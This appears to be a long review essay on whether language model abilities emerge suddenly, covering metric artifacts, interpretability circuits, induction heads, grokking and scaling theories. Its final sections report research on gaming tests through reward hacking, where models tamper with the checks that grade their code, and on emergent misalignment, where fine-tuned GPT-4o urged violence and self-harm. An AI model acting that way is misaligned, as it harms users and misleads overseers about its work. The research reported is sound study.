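An even smaller model provides some evidence of sudden change during training. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a network of 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. During training, they tracked the average length of the words it wrote, how many were real words, and how varied its vocabulary was. They also compared its word statistics with a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. Several of these measures changed together early in training, as the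 output turned from fragments into words, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual at that point.

Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous and so escape the objection to exact match, but this is doubtful for at least one of them, the number of correct words. A five-letter word counts as correct only if all five letters are right, so this number should rise steeply even if the model's accuracy on single letters improves steadily, as in the $p^L$ formula.

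Hong and Hong do avoid another possible illusion, which comes from the scale of the graph. Researchers usually plot scores on a logarithmic scale of size or computation, where each step to the right multiplies the amount by ten. On that scale, a score that grows in proportion to size, from 0.08% to 0.8%, 8% and 80%, looks flat for a long stretch and then leaps. Hong and Hong found their transition on an ordinary scale of training steps. But they studied one model as it trained, so their result can't show that any ability depends on size.

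Experiments on small models have shown that a jump can come from the metric, as in the image networks, or from luck, as in Zhao and colleagues' networks. Finding out which of these explains a particular jump in a large model requires rescoring that model's own answers and, ideally, training several more models of about the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore GPT-3 and LaMDA, but not PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, whose developers had kept them private. Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model is the largest that any of these studies tested both at closely spaced stages of training and with a different metric.

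### What a smooth curve leaves open

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes emergent abilities as ones that appear suddenly, but adds that this suddenness "has been contested". That is a fair description, because much of the apparent jump in arithmetic comes from exact-match scoring, while a threshold remains on some exams even after the metric is changed. The House science committee overlooked the fact that the dispute is only about abruptness.

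Even if every curve were smooth, the abilities would be no less useful. People often need an answer that is entirely right. Suppose a computer program is 100 tokens long and fails if any token is wrong. By the $p^L$ formula, a model that gets each token right 95% of the time writes a working program 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A small, steady improvement in accuracy per token can therefore turn a useless tool into a good one for someone who wants working programs. The formula explains why this change can happen quickly, but it gives no reason to think the change isn't real. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model.

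Researchers also can't tell from the shape of a curve whether developers trained a model for an ability. GPT-3's edit distance on four-digit sums would be the same whether its developers had deliberately added worked sums to the training data or the model had learned addition from ordinary web pages. Researchers have to examine or change the training data to distinguish these cases, as Briakou and colleagues did with translation.

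The most practical result of the dispute is probably that smooth curves could help developers predict abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues advise anyone making forecasts to use continuous metrics, or a test with enough questions to detect very low scores. A developer who had measured edit distance on GPT-3's smaller versions might have expected the largest to be good at addition. But the developer would have had to choose that measure in advance, and the 2024 study found that on multiple-choice tests, even good measurements of the right answer's probability don't reliably predict the score.

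The method also works only for abilities that someone has thought to test. For example, nobody could have drawn a curve for the Wikipedia model's translation of names before Peter Liu and colleagues noticed it.

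## What inside a model explains how it gains an ability?

A test score shows that a model can do a task, but not how. To find out how, researchers in mechanistic interpretability record a model's internal values and change them to see what happens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists Elman's network and Karpathy's cells among its forerunners. GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, became a standard subject because OpenAI had published it and it is small enough to test part by part.

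GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head gives each earlier position in the text a weight, then copies information to the current position, mostly from the positions with the highest weights. An MLP works on each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total at each position, which is a list of numbers, and the final list determines the probabilities for the next token.

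### Choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". One way to find the answer is to list the names so far, drop any that occur twice and give the one that remains. Nobody had trained GPT-2 specifically for this task, but doing it well helps to predict text.

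GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because there the right name had to be more probable than every other token, not just the other name.

To find the parts responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one attention head's output with what it produced when the sentence used three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" shrank, that head mattered. They started with the heads that directly affect the final probabilities, then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back towards the input.

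The resulting circuit, a set of connected parts that together do a task, has 26 attention heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. A second group carries this information to the end of the sentence and lowers the weight that a third group, the "name movers", gives to "John". The name movers therefore give most weight to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Two other heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guess that this might protect the model from heavy penalties when it is wrong.

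They then tested whether the circuit was enough by replacing every other head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. In the full model, the natural logarithm of the right name's probability was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, equivalent to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". With only the circuit's heads intact, the difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original. But Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and the model fails without most of them, so the circuit explains only part of the calculation.

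Knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. The researchers suspect this is because GPT-2's training randomly switched off parts of the network, which encourages the network to develop backups. These backups make such experiments harder to interpret, since a part may be important even if removing it changes nothing.

The hardest test was to remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check whether both responded alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found groups for which the results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

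The account holds that GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting repeated names, and it correctly predicted that repeating "Mary" as well would confuse the model. When the researchers inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, the figure was 0.4%. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later found that GPT-2 small mostly reuses the same circuit when both names repeat, with a few added connections.

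The 87% figure has proved less reliable. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with small changes, such as cutting connections between heads instead of removing whole heads, or swapping in values from one other sentence instead of an average. Scores ranged from below zero to well over 100% depending on the method. Even with a fixed method, the score varied so much between sentences that the circuit matched the full model on average but not in many individual cases.

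This criticism weakens the claim that the circuit is nearly the whole explanation more than it weakens the claims about the circuit's parts, which have separate evidence. For example, in a test of what each head copies, the name movers reproduced the name they were given more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that GPT-2 small has at least two methods for choosing the right name. If the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly", several heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and a name mover uses that mark to select it. If it comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive.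 Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, was more sensitive to the wording of the sentence than to the order of the names.

Despite these doubts, *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls the name task the most replicated in the field. It uses the original list of heads to check whether automatic methods find the right ones. Miller and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead, because removing parts of the model in a different way may produce a different "correct" circuit.

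### Comparing years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any number above 32 makes sense as the next two digits. Over 10,000 sentences, the model assigned valid end years a total probability that was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of invalid ones.

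To find the cause, they changed the start year to 1701 for one part of the model at a time. A part that normally favours years after 1732 then favours years after 1701, including wrong answers like 1715. The circuit they found consists of seven attention heads and the MLPs of the last four layers. The heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs use it to favour later years. No single neuron in these MLPs makes the comparison, but in the MLP they examined most closely, the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons roughly make it when their effects are added together.

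Hanna and colleagues then gave the circuit the real start year and the rest of the model the year 1701. The difference was still 72.7 points, about 89% of the original. When they swapped the two inputs, the difference fell to −36.6 points, so GPT-2 now favoured impossible years.

The same circuit accounted for most of GPT-2's performance when the researchers rewrote the sentence as a range of prices. But it also became active when it shouldn't have. When given the year a war ended and prompted for the year it started, GPT-2 used the circuit to predict a start after the end. It also wrongly repeated YY when completing "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for two digits.

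Gwern Branwen guessed that networks first memorise sums and then switch to a general method. GPT-2 small seems to be between these two stages. It recognises many situations that call for a later number and has a dedicated mechanism for them, but that mechanism may just look up memorised lists of later years. Hanna and colleagues found that the model's internal codes for start years were arranged in numerical order, which looked like the basis for a real comparison. But when they removed most of this information, the difference fell only to 64.7 points.

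### Induction heads

Both circuits were found in a finished model, so they show little about how the model acquired them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic and found one mechanism that forms at an identifiable point.

Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and later A again. When the model processes B, a head in one layer copies information about the previous token into B's position, marking it as "preceded by A". At the second A, an induction head in a later layer gives most weight to B's position because of that information, and copies B from it. This makes B more probable as the next token.

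The opening of *Harry Potter* mentions the Dursleys several times, and their name is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". At a later "urs", an induction head finds the earlier "leys" and raises the probability that "leys" comes next. The same mechanism can make predictions worse. The first time "Mrs Potter" appears, a model with induction heads predicts "Mrs Dursley", because "Dursley" followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

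The rule works for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, so an induction head does more than store which words usually follow which. The name circuit in GPT-2 small also contains induction heads, but there they help locate the first "John" instead of predicting the word after it.

To measure in-context learning, the researchers compared a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. Early in training, the difference was below 0.15. It rose to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve showed a small bump. For large models, this period came only 1–2% of the way through training.

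Models of very different sizes reached roughly the same final score, except single-layer models, which can't form induction heads and barely improved. So this ability appears abruptly during training but hardly depends on scale once a model has at least two layers. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump, because loss reflects partial progress.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong for small models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing these heads at test time eliminated almost all in-context learning. When the researchers changed the design so that even one layer could form induction heads, one-layer models improved too. But the researchers did not remove the heads from their largest models, and for some of these they had only 15 snapshots of training. They rated their evidence for large models as correlational. Perhaps a model learns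 to combine layers in general when induction heads form, which could produce both these heads and other means of using context.

Later researchers intervened more directly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that hindering the formation of induction heads during training lowered the in-context learning score, while encouraging it raised the score. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal version of the task and found that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length,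 so doubling the length would make formation take about four times as long.

These results concern the ability to use earlier text in general. Few-shot learning, of the kind GPT-3 showed, seems to rely mostly on "function vector" heads, whose output represents the task, rather than on induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* To identify function vector heads, they averaged a head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then inserted this average into the model while it processed a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. If the right answer became more probable, the head was carrying information about the task.

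In 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did. Because the two kinds of head tend to resemble each other, Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy little more than removing heads at random. But earlier researchers had compared how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens, and in most models removing induction heads affected that measure more than removing function vector heads did. The earlier researchers had therefore measured a different kind of in-context learning.

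The two mechanisms may still be connected. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads began training as induction heads, but no induction heads began as function vector heads. They speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help a model learn the more complex function vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of labour: removing function vector heads harmed few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, while induction heads eventually mattered more for predicting later tokens.

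### Hidden progress before a jump

Alethea Power and colleagues found that small networks memorised their training problems early and solved new ones only much later. This delayed success is called grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening inside such a network before its scores on new problems rose.

They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. It saw about 30% of the possible pairs, over and over. The trained network had found an unexpected method. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with identities such as

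$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $w$ sets how much of the circle one unit covers. The network used several values of $w$ together to pick out the right answer.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network depended on it at different points in training. They removed the parts of the network's calculation that use these angles and checked how badly it then did on the training problems. At first, when the network had only memorised the answers, the removal made little difference. Later it did more and more harm, even while accuracy on new problems was still poor. In a second test, they kept only the parts that use the angles, and the loss began to fall well before accuracy on new problems jumped.

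The general method developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Training penalised large parameters, which favoured the general method because it needed less storage. The visible jump came late, as the network got rid of what it had memorised.

This is clear evidence that a sudden change in a score can follow gradual internal change. But researchers could build the measures of that internal change only after studying the trained network, so they couldn't have used them to forecast an unknown ability. A large language model usually trains on most of its text only once or a few times, which makes a long memorising phase like this one less likely.

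### Skills that add up to a smooth curve

A single mechanism can form abruptly, but a large model's loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. In this theory, predicting text requires many separate skills or facts, called quanta. A model either has or lacks each quantum, and it learns the most often used ones first.

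They assume that the $k$-th most useful quantum is needed for a fraction of predictions

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Suppose each prediction needs one quantum, and has a penalty of $b$ if the model lacks it and $a$ if the model has it. After the model has learned the first $n$, its average loss is

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

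where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the sum of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ over all $k$. This is a power law, like the one Kaplan and colleagues measured. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss is also a power law in model size.

For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the penalty is 1 when the model lacks the skill a prediction needs and 0 when it has that skill. The first skill is then needed for about 61% of predictions, the second for 15%, the third for 7%, and so on.

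| Skills learned | Predictions that need the latest skill | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 0.392 |
| 2 | 15.2% | 0.240 |
| 4 | 3.8% | 0.135 |
| 8 | 0.95% | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.24% | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.06% | 0.019 |

The average loss soon falls by about half each time the number of skills doubles. But suppose a test depends only on the twelfth skill. Learning that skill takes a model from failing every question to answering them all correctly, yet lowers its average loss by only 0.004. The loss of real language models falls far more slowly than in this example, because the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured is much smaller than 1.

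Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to compute whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of how common it was, and the overall loss fell as a smooth power law. This shows that the theory can work, but the researchers had built the data to fit it.

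Michaud and colleagues then measured the loss of the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the same text, on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting the tokens in this larger group depends on several quanta, or skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then fit both a sudden drop in loss, as the effect of one skill, and a gradual decline, as the effect of many.

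### Combining skills

In 2023 Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal took the scaling law as given, rather than deriving it from skills as Michaud and colleagues did, and asked what it implies about skills. In their theory, each passage of text draws on a random combination of skills, and the model misunderstands fewer passages as the avoidable part of its loss falls.

Their main result concerns tasks that need several skills at once. If a larger model has half the avoidable loss of a smaller one, it should handle pairs of skills about as well as the smaller one handles single skills. Their proof is more involved, but a simple calculation illustrates the result. A model that fails at each skill 10% of the time, independently, fails at about 19% of tasks that need two. A larger model that fails at each skill 5% of the time fails at only about 10% of the two-skill tasks, which is about the smaller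 model's failure rate on single skills.

Unlike the quantization model, this offers an explanation for untrained abilities. With 1,000 skills, there are more than 8 trillion possible groups of five. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens of training text make only 150 billion passages of 100 tokens. If each passage used five skills, the vast majority of groups would never appear, so a model that could handle most of them would be combining skills in ways it had not seen.

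The theories also differ on whether a model gains skills suddenly or gradually. In the quantization model, it learns each skill all at once. Arora and Goyal treat competence as a matter of degree, and in their theory it improves steadily for both single skills and combinations of skills. A task that needs many skills could still produce a steep curve, for the same reason that exact-match scoring does on long answers.

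### Quiet features and stepwise learning

Both theories use loss as a guide to what a model has learned. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that loss can miss important progress. They trained small transformers on ten problems, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network. On six of them, the best model's loss hardly improved over a wide range of computing power, then dropped sharply.

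The researchers looked inside the models for the intermediate results that standard methods use. For addition, one such result is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column. They trained a simple classifier to read the carry from a model's internal values, and compared its results with those from a network with random parameters. The classifier could read the carry while the model's loss was still almost flat. They call this a quiet feature, because the model has learned something useful that its answers don't yet reflect.

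They also erased the carry from models that could already add 16-digit binary numbers. The loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction in the internal values changed almost nothing. This shows that trained models need the carry, but not that learning it triggered the drop in loss. Some quiet features also faded after the drop, perhaps because the models had found another way to represent the same information.

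Quiet features are a problem for the simplest version of the quantization model, in which learning a skill immediately lowers the loss wherever the skill is used. Michaud and colleagues could reply that addition is one quantum and the carry is only part of it. But quanta would then be divisible, and the point in training at which a model learns one may depend on its hidden parts as well as on how often it is used.

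The objection to Arora and Goyal is different. They define skills by what a model can do with text, so computing a carry wouldn't count as a skill until it improved the model's answers. Quiet features are consistent with their theory but show that it can leave out part of how an ability develops. Both problems may be less serious for ordinary language, where models learn many tasks at once and one part may be useful for several of them.

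In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of many small steps on real text. They followed the loss on individual tokens in particular passages across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high, fell within a fairly short period and then levelled off. In runs with different random starting points, the loss on the same token tended to fall at about the same time.

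The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the time when the model learned the token. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. When the researchers gave every token's curve the same average shape and let only the timing differ, they closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. This worked for training time, amount of data and model size.

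This is the best evidence so far for the quantization model's central idea that a smooth curve can be the sum of many localised steps. It is weaker evidence for quanta themselves, because a token is not a skill. The S-shaped fit also identifies one main fall per token, whereas most tokens in the Pythia models improved at several sizes. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured when models learned tokens, not which skills the tokens required, so their results can't show whether models combine skills as Arora and Goyal predict.

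They did show that the timing is useful in practice. When they changed the training data to favour passages whose tokens a model was due to learn in a chosen period, the loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

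## Is "emergent" the right word?

Complexity scientists, who study how large systems such as bird flocks and economies organise themselves, used the word "emergence" long before AI researchers borrowed it. Krakauer and colleagues think AI researchers have mostly misused the word, and would reserve it for cases where a language model succeeds at a task because it has formed a new, simpler internal description of something. A jump in a test score doesn't show this, and neither does success at a task nobody trained the model for.

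### A simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues use "emergence" to mean that a system has reorganised, suddenly or gradually, so that its behaviour can be predicted from bulk quantities. An engineer, for example, can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking any molecules. A sudden improvement is not enough to show emergence, because it can happen without such a reorganisation. A computer program that lacks its final loop fails every time, then works as soon as someone adds the loop.

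Learning makes emergence harder to judge. Water molecules are all alike and follow the same simple rules, so any complicated pattern must come from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. But training adjusts each of a language model's parameters separately, using text full of human knowledge. In a "knowledge-in" system like this, complicated behaviour may simply reflect complicated input, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of emergence from inside the model.

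They list five conditions and consider the word appropriate when at least some of them hold. The table pairs each condition with a finding they consider promising.

| Condition | What it means | Promising finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | A language model that acquired an internal representation of syntax as its loss on a test fell sharply |
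| Criticality | A change in one control variable reorganises the system rapidly | A convolutional network, a type used mostly for images, whose weights reorganised at a certain size |
| Compression | The system itself uses a condensed representation | OthelloGPT's internal map of the game board |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" that can express a large set of data | Units for abstract features in some transformers |
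| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with a different one | Language models that extend a series of measurements without any fine-tuning |

Krakauer and colleagues call only one of these, the convolutional network, an emergent capability outright, and it isn't a language model. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. But another study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues found only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. They call the evidence for emergence in language models provocative but "incomplete".

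Berti and colleagues have since adopted a version of this standard. They ask whether a simple internal mechanism accompanies an ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knew the mechanism could ignore the individual parameters. They write that researchers have not yet applied this test to most of the 137 abilities in the 2022 survey.

Their best candidate comes from Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied how models continue abstract patterns. Given examples of the form ABA, where the first item is repeated at the end, the model has to complete new ones in the same way, whatever the items are. Some attention heads in early layers turn each item into a variable, such as "A". Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and later heads turn the predicted variable back into a word. A simple classifier could read the variable from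 the model's internal values with more than 98% accuracy, even for words it had not been trained on. In 1988, Pinker and Prince complained that the past-tense network had nothing that stood for "any stem", and these heads seem to provide something similar.

Yang and colleagues found this mechanism in models from three families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The four sizes of GPT-2 lacked a robust version of it and did badly at the task. The mechanism could therefore depend on scale, but GPT-2 is also much older and was trained on far less text. Even a well-supported circuit may leave out part of the calculation, as researchers found with GPT-2's circuit for choosing names. It is therefore unclear whether anyone could yet ignore the parameters.

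The small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113 may come closer, since a few angles and a trigonometric identity explain most of what it does. But its developers trained it to add, and Krakauer and colleagues note that people rarely call a system emergent when someone designed or trained it to produce the behaviour. Their conditions don't settle whether a method should count as emergent when the developers planned only the result.

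McKenzie uses a much looser definition, which requires only that the whole have a property its parts lack. No single parameter can translate French, so translation would be emergent in any model that can do it, including one built only to translate. This definition doesn't distinguish GPT-2's French from the output of an ordinary translation program. The stricter definition can, but only after years of work on each ability.

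### Calculators and mathematicians

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They take intelligence to mean doing more with fewer ideas. A calculator is very capable because engineers have built many efficient methods into it, but it can't draw an analogy between two of those methods or adapt one to a new kind of problem. Mathematicians are often poor at arithmetic, but they can carry an idea from one field to another, such as the inverse-square law, which describes gravity, electric forces and sound. Krakauer and colleagues think language models show emergent capability at best.

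One of their examples is an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of brain activity that represented which set was in use. People could also develop it within minutes if someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of change in a language model. The "function vector" heads that represent a task after a few examples look like a modest version of it, though researchers identified them using examples rather than explanations of the task.

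By this definition, results alone can't show that a system is intelligent. Systems built on language models now solve open problems in mathematics, which no calculator could do, but a critic can always reply that they used enormous amounts of computation where a person would have used one good idea. Someone who wants to know what a model can do will probably care more about its capabilities than about whether it is intelligent in this sense.

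### Is it all in-context learning?

Sheng Lu and colleagues made a different objection in "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" (2023). They suspected that larger models do better on many tasks because they are better at using the examples in a prompt, and that researchers had mistaken this one ability for dozens of separate ones.

Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, according to Berti and colleagues. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of them. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which tests memory for facts, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests knowledge of how language works. Lu and colleagues concluded that most of the reported abilities came from in-context learning combined with memory and linguistic knowledge. They also argued that instruction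 fine-tuning improves performance without producing real reasoning.

This is a useful correction to lists that count every test as a separate ability. But without examples, a model may fail to recognise a task it could do, and GPT-3 often failed in this way with French. GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't fit the conclusion well either, because the largest version got about a third of three-digit additions right with no examples.

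Berti and colleagues reply that newer models have made these findings out of date. They cite OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. That score shows that models have improved, but it is weaker evidence on the original question, because developers gave o3 a great deal of further training in reasoning.

A better reply is that models were not explicitly trained to do in-context learning either. It was the main example of emergence in the 2021 Stanford report. Even if Lu and colleagues are right, they have reduced many surprising abilities to one, and someone still has to explain how a model trained to predict text acquired it.

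### A word for almost everything

Later researchers have applied "emergent" to things that the 2022 definition would exclude. Berti and colleagues include reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning. Developers reward the model for solving reasoning problems, so this ability is untrained only in the narrow sense that they don't dictate its strategies. It doesn't have to depend on size either, because further training can improve a model without adding parameters.

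The survey also covers agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. Groups of agents can settle on shared conventions that nobody gave them, and a minority can sometimes change what the group does. This is arguably closer to what complexity scientists mean by emergence than anything in the 2022 survey, because the convention belongs to the group and comes from interactions among its members, as in a flock of birds. The relevant scale, though, is the number of agents rather than the size of the model.

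Some uses contradict each other. In 2025 Sun and Wang examined two collections of published scores, one covering 1,186 models and the other 4,569. They found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests and called the pattern "gradual emergent abilities". That phrase contradicts the usage of Wei and colleagues, who described every emergent ability as sharp. The survey also has a heading for "emergent planning representations". These are signs inside a model, before it starts writing an answer, of features such as the answer's length. Researchers could detect these signs even in models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the signs were only slightly clearer in larger models.

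### Emergent misalignment

The most prominent new use is "emergent misalignment", which Jan Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. They then asked it about other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity.

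How often this happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which ruled out the simplest explanation, that bad code makes a model bad at everything. The model seems to have responded to what the examples implied about whoever was writing the code.

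The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All these datasets produced broad misalignment, while correct answers to similar questions did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, although a reward contains far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the misbehaviour was easy to specify because the model already had some representation of it.

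That suggests emergent misalignment was not entirely untrained. The fine-tuning data contained no plans to harm people, but the original training text contained many villains. Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal values into 2.1 million features and found one, the "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of similar features in four other models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. As with GPT-2's French, the training text contained examples of something that developers had not set out to teach.

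The persona work also gives some reason to call emergent misalignment "emergent" in the complexity scientists' sense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%. A few numbers therefore account for much of the change in behaviour, without reference to individual parameters.

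They don't account for all of it, however. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ considerably in the kinds they showed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model, though heads in the same place don't necessarily have the same function. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause of emergent misalignment unsettled.

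The definition of emergent misalignment doesn't include scale, and the evidence about scale is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all the models, misalignment correlated with size (0.67). Other training data can produce the effect in much smaller models. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it by training a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice.

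Rao and colleagues doubt that the change is as sudden as others have reported. In the usual test, another language model rates each answer from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. A cut-off like this can make gradual change look abrupt, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed with image networks. Rao and colleagues also found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after only about 40 good examples. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they matched the lengths.

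The cut-off can't explain everything, because Schreiber and Goldstein averaged ratings from 0 to 10 and still found a late change. In one run of their largest model, the difference from a model trained on secure code stayed near zero for the first eight of 40 training steps, then grew sharply. By step eight, the model had learned 93% of what it would learn about writing insecure code. This is some evidence of an abrupt change during fine-tuning, which is different from a jump between small and large models.

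A behaviour can stop being unforeseen without any change in the model. Emergent misalignment was unforeseen when Betley and colleagues reported it, because people expected narrow training to have narrow effects. Researchers now produce it on purpose with standard datasets, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on harmful advice has good reason to expect it.

### From cheating to misconduct

Research on reward hacking has stretched the term further. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the tests that check a program. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat this way on coding tasks also showed misalignment in unrelated tests. The misalignment did not require anyone to write a dataset of bad answers, so it could arise by accident in ordinary training.

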